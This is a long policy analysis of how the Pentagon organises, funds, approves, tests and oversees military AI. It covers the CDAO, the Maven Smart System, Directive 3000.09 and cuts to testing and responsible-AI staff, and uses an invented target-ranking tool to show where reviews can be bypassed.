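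The think tank CNAS described "persistent institutional resistance" to AI inside the Pentagon in *Institutional Roadblocks to the Defense Department's Adoption of AI* (2020). It cited a RAND study that found some of the resistance came from people's fear that AI would make them less valuable. CNAS wanted senior leaders to push adoption.

In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks merged the center with the department's chief data officer, the Defense Digital Service, and the staff behind Advana, a data platform first built for the Pentagon's comptroller. The head of the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) reported directly to her. The office had authority over policy, research and purchasing, which normally belong to three different under secretaries, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*.

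The new rank did not settle who was in charge of what. Hicks had asked for a charter defining what the office could decide by June 1, 2022. It was still a draft two years later, according to the DoD Inspector General's 2024 *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* governance of AI. Officials blamed a staff shortage and the amount of coordination required across the department. Coordination gives other offices, including those that stand to lose authority, a chance to object.

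Hicks had made the CDAO responsible for "digital infrastructure", but the chief information officer was already in charge of information systems, and the two offices disagreed about what the phrase covered. The Inspector General found more than 60 directives and other documents that still assigned duties to the four organizations merged into the CDAO, and the drafts in progress would have replaced or cancelled six of them. The merger itself was incomplete because a law required the chief data officer to keep reporting through the chief information officer.

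The CDAO asked the Inspector General to attribute uneven use of AI to the department's "organizationally siloed structure." The Inspector General refused because it had found no evidence for that explanation. The explanation may have been right, but it was also the one most favorable to the CDAO.

### Two readings of the 2025 move

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Feinberg placed the office, which already had a charter, under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy, three months to suggest changes to the charter, and 120 days to recommend what to do with Advana and the Maven Smart System.

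Several former officials saw the move as a demotion. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that when an office is moved away from the deputy secretary, the force hears "This isn't a priority", whatever the intent. He also noted that Feinberg's memo left out the office's ties to the combatant commands, which had tested and used its software.

In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) predicted that AI projects would now have to go through the ordinary budget process, which had slowed them before. They also thought putting AI in a research office would suggest it was still an experiment. As evidence, they cited CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect every service's sensors, weapons and commanders. The plan was widely criticized at first, but under the CDAO it had a basic working version after 18 months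 and was in use worldwide six months later.

Radha Plumb had run the CDAO and Michael Horowitz had worked on Pentagon policy, so they were partly defending their own record. But the Pentagon had tried a similar arrangement with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. The unit once reported to the research under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence". Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary.

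An unnamed defense official promised that the 2025 move would add no layers of review. In Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026), Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting second-in-command, said the move had made AI more prominent and the office faster. He said, for example, that the office no longer had to run its own business staff and could concentrate on delivering software. Mapes could be expected to speak well of his superiors' decision, but his example is specific and believable.

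In January 2026 Hegseth extended the arrangement. In the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), he complained, "Multiple organizations fight for the same mission". He made Michael the department's only chief technology officer and put six bodies under him: the CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit, DARPA, the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Test Resource Management Center and the Office of Strategic Capital. He also replaced three committees with one that Michael chairs.

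Some of the six bodies kept more independence than others. Michael's supervision of the Defense Innovation Unit is limited by its director's legal relationship with the Secretary, and the Strategic Capabilities Office has similar protection for its link to the deputy secretary. Hegseth also ordered the paperwork to make both offices "field activities", a more durable legal status. For the CDAO, he only confirmed that it would stay under Michael.

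Mike Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit, welcomed the new order in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. "We kind of had 1,000 flowers bloom, and it became confusing," he said. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, thought the department was turning the CDAO into a data office rather than a clearinghouse for every AI program. He approved because he sees AI as something like electricity, which many systems need and no single office should own.

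### Did adoption slow down?

The feared slowdown did not happen. GenAI.mil opened less than four months after the move. In his *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026) to a House subcommittee in May 2026, Michael reported 1.4 million users and 65 million prompts in the platform's first five months. He also said that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had nine writers use it to produce an operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Such an order had previously taken six to nine months.

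Those totals come to about 46 prompts per user, or perhaps two or three a week. Many people had tried the tool, but the average user relied on it for little of their daily work.

Maven offers a better comparison, because it was already growing before the move. Its maker, Palantir, says the number of users doubled every six months for more than two years, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. At Palantir's stated pace, that number would grow about 2.5 times in eight months, which fits the roughly 50,000 users a Pentagon official reported for January 2026. The same pace would have brought the total to about 126,000 by September, and the official gave the figure as "over 100,000".

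Maven grew about as fast after the reorganization as before it, or slightly more slowly, even with a war driving up demand. The counts are rough, and growth usually slows as a system runs out of new users. Still, the counts give little support to the prediction of a slowdown or to the office's claim that the new structure sped things up.

Horowitz had said the move could work if the services were already adopting AI on their own, and Maven's growth suggests that many users were. The critics also assumed that an office further from the deputy secretary would get less of the deputy's attention. But Feinberg personally signed the order that made Maven permanent seven months after he moved the CDAO down. That risk may appear only under a deputy secretary who cares less about AI, because the head of the office would then need an under secretary's help to be heard.

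### Maven acquires a constituency

Control of Maven has moved as often as control of the AI office. Maven began in 2017 under the Pentagon's intelligence staff. In 2022 officials began to divide it between the CDAO, which paid for the Maven Smart System's licenses and managed its text features, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handled the computer vision. On March 9, 2026, Feinberg ordered the NGA to hand its responsibilities for the system to the CDAO.

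| Date | Central AI office | Control of Maven |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | Under secretary for intelligence |
| 2018 | Joint AI Center, under the chief information officer | Under secretary for intelligence |
| 2022 | CDAO, under the deputy secretary | Split, mainly between the NGA and the CDAO |
| August 2025 | CDAO, under Michael | Still split |
| March 2026 | CDAO, under Michael | Feinberg orders the Smart System moved to the CDAO |
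| November 2026 | Renamed the Super Intelligence Office | Super Intelligence Office |

The same order made the Maven Smart System a program of record, with a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million in fiscal year 2025 on the program that pays for Maven licenses and related software, and $240 million in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). For 2027 it asked Congress for more than $2 billion, including over $1.5 billion to give more people access to Maven. It plans to ask for over $1.9 billion in each of the following four years.

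If Congress agrees, the program will cost more than $9.6 billion over five years. Many people would then have a reason to defend it, most obviously those at Palantir. The company's first Maven Smart System contract, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million and initially covered five combatant commands. A year later, the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

The commands are another source of support. Northern Command, which defends North America, welcomed the "long-term stability and dedicated resources", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Harper reported that James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said at a September conference that "Everybody wants this", though Mazol's own part of the department supplies the system. Outside the Pentagon, the Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security, also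 plans to use Maven, according to Harper's *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026).

Maven is also becoming harder to remove. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems. The military also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Once Maven has replaced the alternatives, the AI office will hardly need a rule requiring people to use it.

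### What the services gain and lose

The armed services get access to data from each other's sensors and a system funded largely with central money. The Army also gains some influence over purchasing, because Feinberg moved all the Maven contracts onto an existing Army agreement with Palantir.

In return, the services have less say over which product they use and take on the work of supporting it. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, a former Navy officer, said that Maven had not needed program-of-record status to succeed, and that the status was a signal to the services to take over training and maintenance. She told DefenseScoop that Maven had grown so quickly because it had "very little structure", and she worried that the new status would stifle it (*Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, 2026).

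The military services could end up paying for software that Deputy Secretary Feinberg chose. In August 2026 he told officials to spend up to $243.9 million on Palantir services through March 2027, and to work with the military services on finding money for the 21 months after that, according to *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (Vincent, 2026). This was probably not Maven money, because he wrote about delays in making munitions and named no product.

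The secret drone programs of the Vietnam era are a warning about central funding because they had few defenders in the Air Force's budget fights. Maven has an advantage over them because more than 100,000 people use it openly. But its popularity with users doesn't mean a service chief would give up aircraft for it, and nobody has yet had to make that choice.

The services keep control of the AI inside their own weapons. Hegseth wrote in the January memorandum that "Innovation cannot be centralized" and that program offices "own the last mile". Starting with the 2028 budget, the officials who manage the services' weapons portfolios must set aside money for inserting new technology. Michael's committee can review how these officials spend it, but the officials still answer to their service's head of purchasing.

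Computing power may give the center more leverage. According to Harper, Mazol also said at the September conference that the military cannot train AI on classified data in commercial data centers. The Pentagon wants Congress to fund secure, government-owned data centers under a program called AI Arsenal. Services that depend on them would probably need central approval for their largest projects.

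### Safety work in a faster office

The CDAO also housed the Pentagon's work on responsible AI. It published a strategy in June 2022 and later produced a toolkit to help project teams find and track risks. For three years, the head of the CDAO could take a problem straight to the deputy secretary. But the toolkit was voluntary, so program managers could ignore it. A rule requiring its use would have done more for safety than the direct reporting line did.

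Since the move, the head of the AI office has had to take such concerns to Michael, who is responsible for getting AI into use quickly. According to Air University, Michael's staff also includes the team that can waive requirements not set by statute and refer other causes of delay to the deputy secretary. The 2026 law article *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that these waivers turn oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception".

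Maven's sponsor and its security reviewer now report to the same person. Before software can run on a military network, an authorizing official must accept the security risk. The NGA did this for the Maven Smart System until Feinberg transferred the duty to Michael's organization, which now also runs the program. The NGA was not neutral, since it built some of Maven's AI, but it could refuse approval without defying the program's boss.

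Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" in the March order, and officials repeated this in the budget request. If the request passes, Maven will have steady money for tests and for the formal training that Probasco said its users lacked. But Feinberg also allowed Michael's staff to change the timeline of any transition task that would hurt delivery to troops. Clark found no explanation in the January strategy of how the Pentagon would establish that an AI system's results are accurate enough to use.

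A central system can make some safety work easier because one team can correct a fault once for every user, but a fault also reaches every user at once. Michael discovered a related weakness when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over contract terms. He said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and would never be again. The department is adding other companies' models, but it still has only one supplier for the Maven Smart System.

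In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programs would continue "uninterrupted". The renaming gave the office no new authority, but it accompanied the website redesign that left only Stanley and Mapes listed.

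A source told Vincent that the Army colonel who had directed the Maven Smart System had left and that several other senior jobs were empty. The Pentagon would not say who had replaced her. In March, Feinberg had justified the program of record partly by promising "clear lines of accountability". Members of Congress can still insist that the Pentagon name her successor before they vote on the $2 billion.

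## Clearance: how buyers, lawyers and policy staff approve a military AI system

An AI system with funding and a powerful sponsor still needs approval from other offices before it can be used. Suppose a combatant command wants Shortlist, an invented tool that uses a language model to read intelligence reports and rank possible targets. Shortlist controls no weapon, and an officer studies the ranking and decides what to strike. Commanders already use Maven for similar work.

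Some of Shortlist's reviewers have a veto, such as the official who grants security authorization. Others only advise, and the sponsor can ignore them, though a written warning can be embarrassing after an accident. Under some procedures, a reviewer who hasn't objected by a deadline counts as having agreed. NATO makes many decisions this way and calls it the silence procedure. An overworked office delays everything it reviews if it has a veto, but under a silence rule it approves things that nobody there has read.

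Sponsors can resent even quick and reasonable reviewers, because small risks of delay add up. If seven offices each have a 90% chance of finishing on time, independently of one another, the chance that all seven do is less than 50%.

The steps in the table often overlap, and a sponsor can skip some of them.

| Step | Who decides | What they check | A way around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The command or service that wants the tool | Whether existing tools meet the need | Accept it as a new feature of software already in use |
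| Funding | Budget staff, then Congress | Priority, and whether Congress has approved the purpose | Pay from an existing program |
| Contract | Contracting officer | Price, competition and terms | Use an agreement outside the ordinary purchasing rules |
| Security authorization | Authorizing official | Risk to the network and its data | Run the tool on an authorized platform |
| Legal review | Service lawyers, sometimes with the general counsel | Treaties and the law of war | Argue that the tool is not a weapon |
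| Policy review | Three senior officials | Human judgment, limits on attacks, test plans | Claim an exemption or request a waiver |
| Testing | The sponsor's service, and the Pentagon's operational tester for selected programs | Performance in realistic conditions | Stay off the operational tester's list |
| Fielding | The service or command | Training, support and earlier approvals | Call it an experiment |
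| Rules for use | The commander, with legal advice | Who may approve a strike, and on what evidence | Loosen the rules later |

### Buying what nobody asked for

Shortlist is easiest to make safer when its requirement is being written. A lawyer or tester could insist then, before anyone has built it, that it show the evidence behind each ranking. But there may be no written requirement. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon. In one of the 13, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot, which the vendor had offered but the agency had never listed as a need.

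Shortlist could arrive the same way, as an upgrade to software the command already uses. GAO found that agencies get new features faster when vendors take the lead, but that their contracts may then have no terms about AI. This exposes them to unexpected costs and "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability. A targeting model could drift if the enemy changed its vehicles or habits, and the contract might not require anyone to check for it.

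At the funding step, a delayed sponsor can lose its money, because appropriations for running costs usually expire when the fiscal year ends. A new program may also need permission from Congress as a "new start", as the armed Predator did. Paying for Shortlist as part of an existing program avoids both problems, and Congress may then never discuss the system.

A contracting officer then settles the terms. Ordinary federal contracts come with many standard clauses, but the Pentagon can also use "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from the purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements don't automatically include some standard protections, such as clauses that let the government examine a contractor's costs. Officials decide which ones to include, so the government's protection depends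 heavily on their experience.

GAO found that the agencies were doing little to build that experience. The White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned from buying AI, but officials at all four agencies said they weren't ready to because their own policies did not require them to collect those lessons. An officer writing the contract for Shortlist would therefore have no systematic record of which testing terms had worked elsewhere. The budget office's guidance encourages agencies to test an AI product before awarding a contract but does not require it.

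All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect these lessons. Thirteen purchases are too few to represent the whole government, and the Pentagon, unlike most agencies, does not have to publish a list of its AI projects. Still, GAO's account is a useful check on explanations based on rivalry. A contract can lack a testing clause because someone opposed it or because its writers had never seen a good one.

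The terms will matter more as vendors replace their models. President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on June 5, 2026, restricts vendors' ability to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The restriction protects commanders from losing a tool during a war. It could also stop a company from replacing a model that testers had approved.

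### Permission to run

The authorizing official decides whether Shortlist might expose secrets or give intruders a way into the network. That decision has little to do with how well Shortlist ranks targets. Frontier models go out of date within months, so a slow approval may cover a model the vendor has already replaced.

The simplest way around a separate authorization is to put Shortlist on a platform that already has one, such as Maven. The command might also skip the purchase and have its own staff write a simple version with an AI coding tool. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, approved procedures for AI-assisted software development that took effect on September 8, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). These procedures could make building the tool in-house more orderly and more tempting.

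### Do lawyers restrain or enable?

Lawyers in the armed services review new weapons under the law of war. They traditionally check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target. These tests are easier to apply to a weapon like poison gas than to software that produces a list of possible targets.

Such reviews probably restrain the military. Some of their effect leaves no record because officers drop ideas they expect the lawyers to reject. Officials also hesitate to overrule a written legal objection, since they would share the blame if something went wrong. Air Force lawyers stopped work on the armed Predator for ten days even though a four-star general wanted the drone armed.

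But the Predator also suggests that legal review can help a weapon's sponsors. Once the Pentagon's treaty committee had cleared the drone, its sponsors had an official answer to anyone who thought it broke the INF treaty. A favorable legal opinion protects the commander who uses a weapon and the company that makes it. The review is also narrow, because a weapon passes if troops can use it lawfully, even if they will often be tempted to use it badly.

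The same lawyer can restrain one military AI project and enable another. Lawyers probably restrain projects most when they can point to a treaty or statute and the engineers can still change the design. They do more to enable projects when the rules are vague and the sponsor is impatient. Hegseth's dismissals of senior military lawyers in 2025 may have made others less willing to refuse approval.

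No treaty deals with ranking software, so a weapons review would be unlikely to stop Shortlist. The lawyer who advises the commander on particular strikes has a better chance of catching its mistakes. But one legal desk working around the clock on the Iran war's 340 targets a day would have about four minutes for each. It would have 17 seconds for each at 5,000 a day, the number an official thought possible with Claude.

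### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the policy was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not mean to hit. In January 2023, Deputy Secretary Hicks approved a revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09.

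The directive requires extra approvals for some weapons but bans none. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Choosing a particular formation of tanks counts as selecting a target, for example, but sending a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model doesn't.

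Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the policy chief and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary who oversees purchasing. They verify, among other things, that:

- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
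- the weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or get further instructions from its operator;
- testing is adequate, or at the earlier stage that the plans for it are;
- lawyers have completed their review.

Each of these officials can veto a request. The directive sets no deadline for them, so they can also block a request by leaving it unread. The working group of lawyers, testers and policy staff only advises them. If a service asks, the group can also advise it on whether a weapon needs the review at all. Emil Michael holds one of the vetoes before development. His main task is to get AI into use quickly, so any resistance at that stage would more likely come from the other two officials.

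Several kinds of autonomous weapon need no senior review. The largest exemption is for weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one by one. These weapons qualify only if a person can intervene and the targets are equipment rather than people. A similar exemption covers weapons that protect drones deployed on operations. Non-lethal weapons that work without physical force, such as jammers, are exempt when their targets are equipment. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

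The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need". Any of the officials who sign may request the waiver, so an official who wants a weapon can bypass one who is blocking it. The waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers, so a sponsor who uses one will draw some outside attention.

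Very little is public about how the review has worked. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had ever been required to go through it, either because none had met the criteria or because the department had waived the review for any that did. Officials were less clear in a briefing soon afterward, and in June 2026 DefenseScoop still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about the subject.

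An empty record could mean that the rule was irrelevant because few weapons that choose their own targets were ready to field, or that it worked because sponsors kept a person in the process to avoid three more signatures. The public evidence doesn't show which is true, so it's hard to credit the directive with restraint or blame it for delay.

The administration was nonetheless concerned about delay. Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Public reporting does not show whether the Pentagon has finished the update. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth in June that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary might trigger an accident on an ally's territory so that the ally would expel American forces.

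The Senate Armed Services Committee voted instead to write the existing review into law. Its draft, described by the Arms Control Association, largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the language. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, which probably made the restrictions easier to accept. If the draft becomes law, neither the Barrier Removal Board nor an annual rewrite could remove the review.

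### A ranking that nobody refuses

Shortlist's sponsor can avoid most of this by labeling it "decision support", because Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. However, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out possible targets to operators or rank selected targets. The same ranking software could therefore fall under the directive if engineers built it into a drone's controls, but not if it ran on a computer at headquarters.

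The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system to include the equipment and services that a weapon needs, so a critic could argue that Shortlist is part of one. The sponsor would reply that the bombs work without it. Even if the critic won, Shortlist would be semi-autonomous at most, so it would need legal review and rigorous testing but no senior approval.

Suppose officers then accept 95 percent of Shortlist's suggestions. The critic could point out that the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which Shortlist does. The sponsor would answer that the officers still control the decision because they can refuse. The wording favors the sponsor, since the directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous based on how people intend it to work. Commanders need approval to use a weapon outside its exempt category, but the directive gives no test for when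 an officer's control has become a formality.

The acceptance rate is a poor test of how carefully officers check targets. If Shortlist suggests 200 targets, 10 of them mistakes, a careful team might reject 8 of the mistakes and 2 good targets, while a careless team might reject 10 targets more or less at random. Both teams accept 95 percent, but the careful team approves 2 mistaken targets and the careless team usually approves 9 or 10. To tell them apart, testers would have to plant known mistakes in the list and count how many the officers catch.

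There are good reasons to expect carelessness. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, review the concern that decision aids worsen automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. How a system frames the options can also distort judgment. An officer who sees Shortlist's top ten targets may never consider the eleventh, or the option of not striking at all.

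That doesn't mean Shortlist should count as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that it should, or at least that the Pentagon should treat the software linking detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. Wood and colleagues want separate rules for separate kinds of system, because a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. The senior review supports their view, since its signers check whether a weapon will stop when it should, which doesn't suit software that never fires. A rule for Shortlist would need to cover how much time officers have, what evidence they see and how often they catch planted errors.

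### Testing, fielding and rules for use

If Shortlist counts as a weapon system, the directive requires realistic testing however the sponsor bought it. Otherwise, the sponsor has much more freedom to decide how much testing is enough. The Pentagon's director of operational testing approves test plans only for major programs and others the office has chosen to oversee, and the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

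The Pentagon's faster buying routes can have better testing rules than its slower ones. GAO found in a December 2025 review that the policies for buying software and for urgent needs reflected some good commercial practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly, while those for major weapons largely did not. A sponsor who chooses the software route for Shortlist might therefore get more useful tests, provided the tests are carried out.

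Updates are a harder problem. The directive requires new tests when a weapon's software changes, and a new senior review if an autonomous weapon's algorithms have become substantially different. If Shortlist's vendor releases a better model every four months and testing takes six, the tested model will always be out of date by the time the results arrive. A sponsor might then propose a silence rule, under which updates go ahead unless the testers object within a set period, such as ten days. The testers would lose their veto over an update if they didn't object in time.

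Sponsors can also put off the fielding decision by calling Shortlist an experiment. The directive counts a prototype weapon as fielded once troops use it in operations, but not while it is in a test, exercise or experiment. The distinction is harder to draw when a command tries out new tools during a war, as Transportation Command did with its apps. Once officers depend on Shortlist, the reviewers have to justify taking it away. As in the example of the three offices and the armed drone, a veto is much weaker when the system stays in use by default.

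Hegseth has also used his authority to cut approvals. In November 2026 he reissued guidance meant to speed up the buying and fielding of weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Many of these weapons defend bases and would already be exempt from the senior review, so much of the delay he wanted to remove must come from ordinary purchasing and testing. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), in July he had created a "direct reporting" manager for unmanned systems, whose title suggests a shorter route to senior leaders for sponsors of drones.

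The last controls on Shortlist are the commander's rules for using it. A commander could require a second source for every target, or a lawyer's approval for any strike near homes. These rules add minutes rather than months of delay, and a commander can drop them overnight without consulting the offices that approved the software.

It is doubtful that anyone would notice a problem once a system is in use. For a report in October 2026, GAO surveyed officials on 10 Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, which come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. Some of the projects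 were at an early stage, so these answers may improve.

The Senate committee's draft would set up a repository for failures and near misses and require systems to keep records of how they selected targets. Without those records, investigators of a bad strike might not be able to tell whether the officer had checked Shortlist's suggestion or only clicked on it.

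## Independence: what protects testers, lawyers and safety staff

A reviewer with the power to block a system may still give in if the system's sponsor can fire the reviewer, move the reviewer's staff or keep an objection secret. Independence is protection against this kind of pressure. Four questions show how much of it an office has:

- Does a statute create the office, so that the Secretary cannot abolish it by memo?
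- Does its head report to someone other than the sponsor of the systems it reviews?
- Does it have staff and money of its own?
- Can it take its findings to Congress or the public without the sponsor's permission?

### The test office on paper

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. A letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) traces the law to two scandals, the malfunctioning of M16 rifles in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

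PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the current statute, under which the President appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent. The President can remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director can give the Secretary views directly, without anyone's approval, and is independent of the officials who develop and buy weapons, including Emil Michael. The director can see any relevant record in the department and send observers to any operational test. Congress receives the office's annual report at the same time as the Secretary. The armed services can add comments in an appendix but cannot edit the report.

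Congress has fixed problems in this law several times. In 1993 it deleted a sentence requiring the director to report personally to the Secretary, and a year later it gave the director the current right to speak to the Secretary directly. In 2021 it removed an expiry date that would have ended the annual reports in January 2026. The office then planned to restrict access to some unclassified findings, and in 2022 Congress required a public version of the reports.

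The director can veto a major program's test plan but not the weapon itself. The Pentagon cannot move such a program into full production until Congress has the director's report on it, but the report does not have to be favorable. A Secretary can therefore buy a weapon that failed its tests, though Congress will know that it failed. The statute also lets the director designate other programs as major, which could include an AI system that costs too little to qualify automatically.

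### What the 2025 cuts did

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to one senior executive and ended all contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

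The size of the cut depends on whether one counts authorized civilian positions or only filled ones. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counted 126 authorized positions before the order, which makes the loss 76 percent. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilians at work, which makes it about 63 percent.

The office had recovered to 45 authorized positions by January 2026. Ten of the 15 restored positions went to cyber testing and to space and strategic weapons. The group that covers land warfare had 19 positions before the cut and now has five. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. That directorate's work presumably included AI.

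Hegseth's complaint about duplication has some basis, because the services already run operational tests and the central office mostly oversees them. But Congress created the overlap on purpose, because the services want the weapons they test. The cost argument is weaker, since the promised saving is about 0.03 percent of the $890 billion that Congress authorized for defense in fiscal 2026. As of May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress any analysis to justify the cut.

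The more serious argument for less testing is speed. In November 2025 Hegseth said the Pentagon would accept more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less risk in combat. Troops who wait years for a weapon are in danger too, and testing a weapon that works only delays it. However, operational testing is also how the Pentagon finds out that a weapon will fail in combat. Whether less testing makes troops safer depends on how often the tests find serious faults and how long the tests take. The testing office's annual reports would be the obvious place to look.

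The Pentagon has taken those reports off the office's website (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded that it restore them, arguing that Congress has always intended the public to see them. The statute requires an unclassified version for Congress but does not mention a website, so the Pentagon may be complying with its wording. If so, nothing obvious prevents the committees from publishing the reports themselves.

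GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some of the office's work but had reduced its capacity to oversee weapons. Staff had to take on more programs, some in fields they did not know. They lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract ended, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly level with two-star generals. Their replacements rank lower, which matters when they have to tell a general that a program needs more tests.

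The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts explain only part of the drop, because some programs had finished testing and others had ended or merged. In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programs on one of the Pentagon's fast purchasing routes. Staff told GAO that the services could use that route to avoid testing requirements.

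GAO identified a risk but did not report any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. That is only mildly reassuring, since the test office is the office most likely to discover such a case.

### A team that nobody abolished

The Pentagon's responsible-AI staff have almost none of the test office's protections. They are a division of the central AI office, which has answered to Michael since August 2025, and their ten positions come from a 2023 department memo. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, their task was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to "streamline" policy barriers.

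*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that only three of the office's ten positions were filled in February 2026. One of the ten was for an AI ethicist. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. Meanwhile, the department had counted 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was higher.

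The team's main link to the rest of the department is a working council, set up in 2021, that did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). During the gap, Air Force officials were building their own oversight structure and had trouble learning what other parts of the military did. The Marine Corps reported that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the targeting work takes place.

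The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, when the head of the AI office still reported directly to the deputy secretary, so neither hostility from the top nor a weak reporting line explains the lapse. Managers gave the safety staff more urgent work, so nobody had to overrule them. The council still has no charter that says how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

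The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI contained 64 lines of work, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026. Hegseth's January strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible AI", which, GAO noted, now includes using models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses.

### Lawyers and the civilian harm office

In February 2025 Hegseth announced that he was replacing the judge advocates general, the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he did not want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief."

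Military lawyers have one unusual legal protection. Since 2004, the law has forbidden anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with the independent advice they give service leaders or, in the field, commanders. This does not protect a judge advocate general's job, because the President can end the term early.

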